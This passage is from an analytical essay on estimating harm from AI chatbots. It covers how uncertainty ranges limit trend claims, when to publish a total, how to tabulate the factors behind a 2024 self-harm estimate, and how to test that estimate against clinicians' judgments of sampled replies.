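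The uncertainty is large compared with the trend. Under the researchers' assumptions, harm per conversation could have fallen by as much as 82% or risen by as much as 73%. This conflicts with their own rule of thumb that a trend should be at least as large as the uncertainty around it.

The weight also depends on choices the researchers could reasonably have made differently. They drew harm and exposure independently, although they had calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users affects both and cancels when harm is divided by exposure. Allowing for this raises the weight to about 80%. But if replies stayed as bad as GPT-4o's until October 2025 and then improved by the 52% that clinicians found, harm per conversation falls by only 19% between the two years, and the weight drops to about 18% with the original uncertainty factors.

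A measured trend can point in the wrong direction if the bias changes by more than the trend itself. Here, the true rate per conversation would have risen if the relation between test scores and ordinary use had shifted by a factor of more than 1.8. That shift is modest compared with the 23-fold difference that can occur between tests of the same model's failure rate.

### When to publish a total

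Mengesha and colleagues' rule is to give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. This means an uncertainty factor above 10, because the top of the range is the bottom multiplied by the square of that factor. The example of 6,000 injuries passes if its errors are independent, since the range is then 1,400 to 26,000, a factor of about 19, but it fails if the errors move together, since the range is then 500 to 72,000, a factor of 144. Whether the 2024 self-harm total passes also depends on whether its errors are independent, so an estimator has to explain why she treats them that way.

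The researchers applied this rule to wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases in 2024, and seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 facial-recognition searches by April 2023. Most searches by state and local police go uncounted. The researchers gave no total because the two figures were four orders of magnitude apart and nothing connected them. They still reported the documented cases as a useful minimum.

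A factor of 100 is only a convention, and a much wider range is acceptable if even its lower end would justify action.

A published total should list every factor, where it came from and why it might be wrong. For the 2024 self-harm estimate, the list might look like this:

| Factor | Value | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 140 million, rising to about 290 million | Published user counts | Straight lines fill in missing months |
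| Share in the US | 18% | A statistics website | One value for both years |
| ChatGPT's share of chatbot use | 75%, falling to about 69% | Web-traffic data | Visits stand in for users |
| Users who need support | 0.15% | OpenAI, October 2025 | Measured after the period, with a narrower definition |
| Undesired replies | 60% | Derived from OpenAI's tests | Hard conversations stand in for ordinary ones |

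The estimator should also say whether the central figure is a mean or a median, and whether the range covers only random error or also doubts about the assumptions. A reader who thinks the 60% should be 17% can then quickly correct the total.

Finally, the estimator should name a measurement that could prove the total wrong, and say in advance what result would do so. Otherwise a disagreement is easy to explain away. Williams and colleagues estimated 23,000 hospital stays for Valley fever, while a national sample of hospital records implied 9,300. They argue that the records miss many cases because doctors misdiagnose the disease. They may well be right, but in that case the records were a poor test of their estimate.

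A company that still has its 2024 logs could run a fairer test of the self-harm estimate at modest cost. It could randomly sample 100 conversations in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask outside clinicians to judge the replies. If 60% really fell short, the sample should contain between about 50 and 70 failures. Clinicians disagree about roughly a quarter of such replies, so a count of 45 would prove little, but a count of 15 would mean that the estimate for that company's chatbot was about four times too high.
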